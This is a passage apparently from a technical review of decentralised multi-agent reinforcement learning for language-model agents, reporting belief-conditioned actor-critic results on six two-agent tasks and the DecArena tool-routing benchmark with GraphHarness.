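Even with a central critic, each agent must infer from its own history what its partner has seen and will do next. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) adds a small recurrent network that summarises the information available to each agent. During training, this network learns to predict hidden facts about the task and the partner's actions. The agent's language model receives the summary along with its usual text history.

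Chen and colleagues tested this on six two-agent tasks that last two to four turns. The table compares it with a central-critic method that uses only the text histories, and with a single trained model.

| Task | Test cases | Single model | Central critic | Central critic with beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering resources in Minecraft | 7 | 70.1 | 78.4 | 92.8 |
| Building a bridge in Minecraft | 3 | 30.1 | 80.6 | 94.4 |
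| Searching in several languages | 30 | 51.9 | 45.1 | 53.2 |
| Combining several sources | 15 | 19.7 | 47.6 | 58.5 |
| Operating a simulated phone | 15 | 55.8 | 59.2 | 77.5 |
| Reorganising files | 13 | 66.9 | 58.9 | 73.0 |

The beliefs raised the score on every task by 8 to 18 points. Predicting only the hidden facts or only the partner's actions also helped, but less than predicting both. In the phone task, one agent can look up information and the other can change settings, so each has to keep track of what the other still needs. A recurrent memory was useful here even though the language models could already read their whole history.

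The ordinary central-critic team did worse than a single model in two of the tasks. Splitting the work has a clear disadvantage when reorganising files, for example, because one agent can only read and the other can only write. One agent has to pass every file location to the other, while a single model can do both jobs.

These gains come from more centralised training. The prediction labels come from the environment's hidden state, the critic combines all the agents' summaries, and the agents share one belief network. Chen and colleagues did not test agents that learned separately.

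### Large networks of language models

*DecArena* (Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues, 2026) tests decentralised teams on a much larger scale. It distributes more than 100,000 software tools among agents in a network. Each agent knows only its own tools and its immediate neighbours, and only one agent sees the task at the start. To complete it, the team must find the owners of up to five tools by passing requests from neighbour to neighbour, then apply the tools in the right order. The team succeeds only if the final output is exactly right.

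In a recent study by Cheng and colleagues, language-model agents struggled to find tools that belonged to distant agents, and standard reinforcement learning did not reliably fix this. The researchers fine-tuned a shared policy on successful attempts and then trained it further with GRPO, so the study did not test separate learners. Separate learners would probably find the task even harder, because they would lack the shared policy's pooled experience.

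GraphHarness is a system that first teaches the agents about the network's structure and then improves how they route requests as they gain experience. Cheng and colleagues report that it raised task success by 48.5 points over the baselines.

Reinforcement learning is difficult here for a similar reason to the one in the all-or-nothing game. If every agent has five neighbours and forwards a request to one of them at random, the request follows a particular three-link route on average once in 125 attempts. An agent that forwards the request correctly still earns nothing if a later agent forwards it wrongly.
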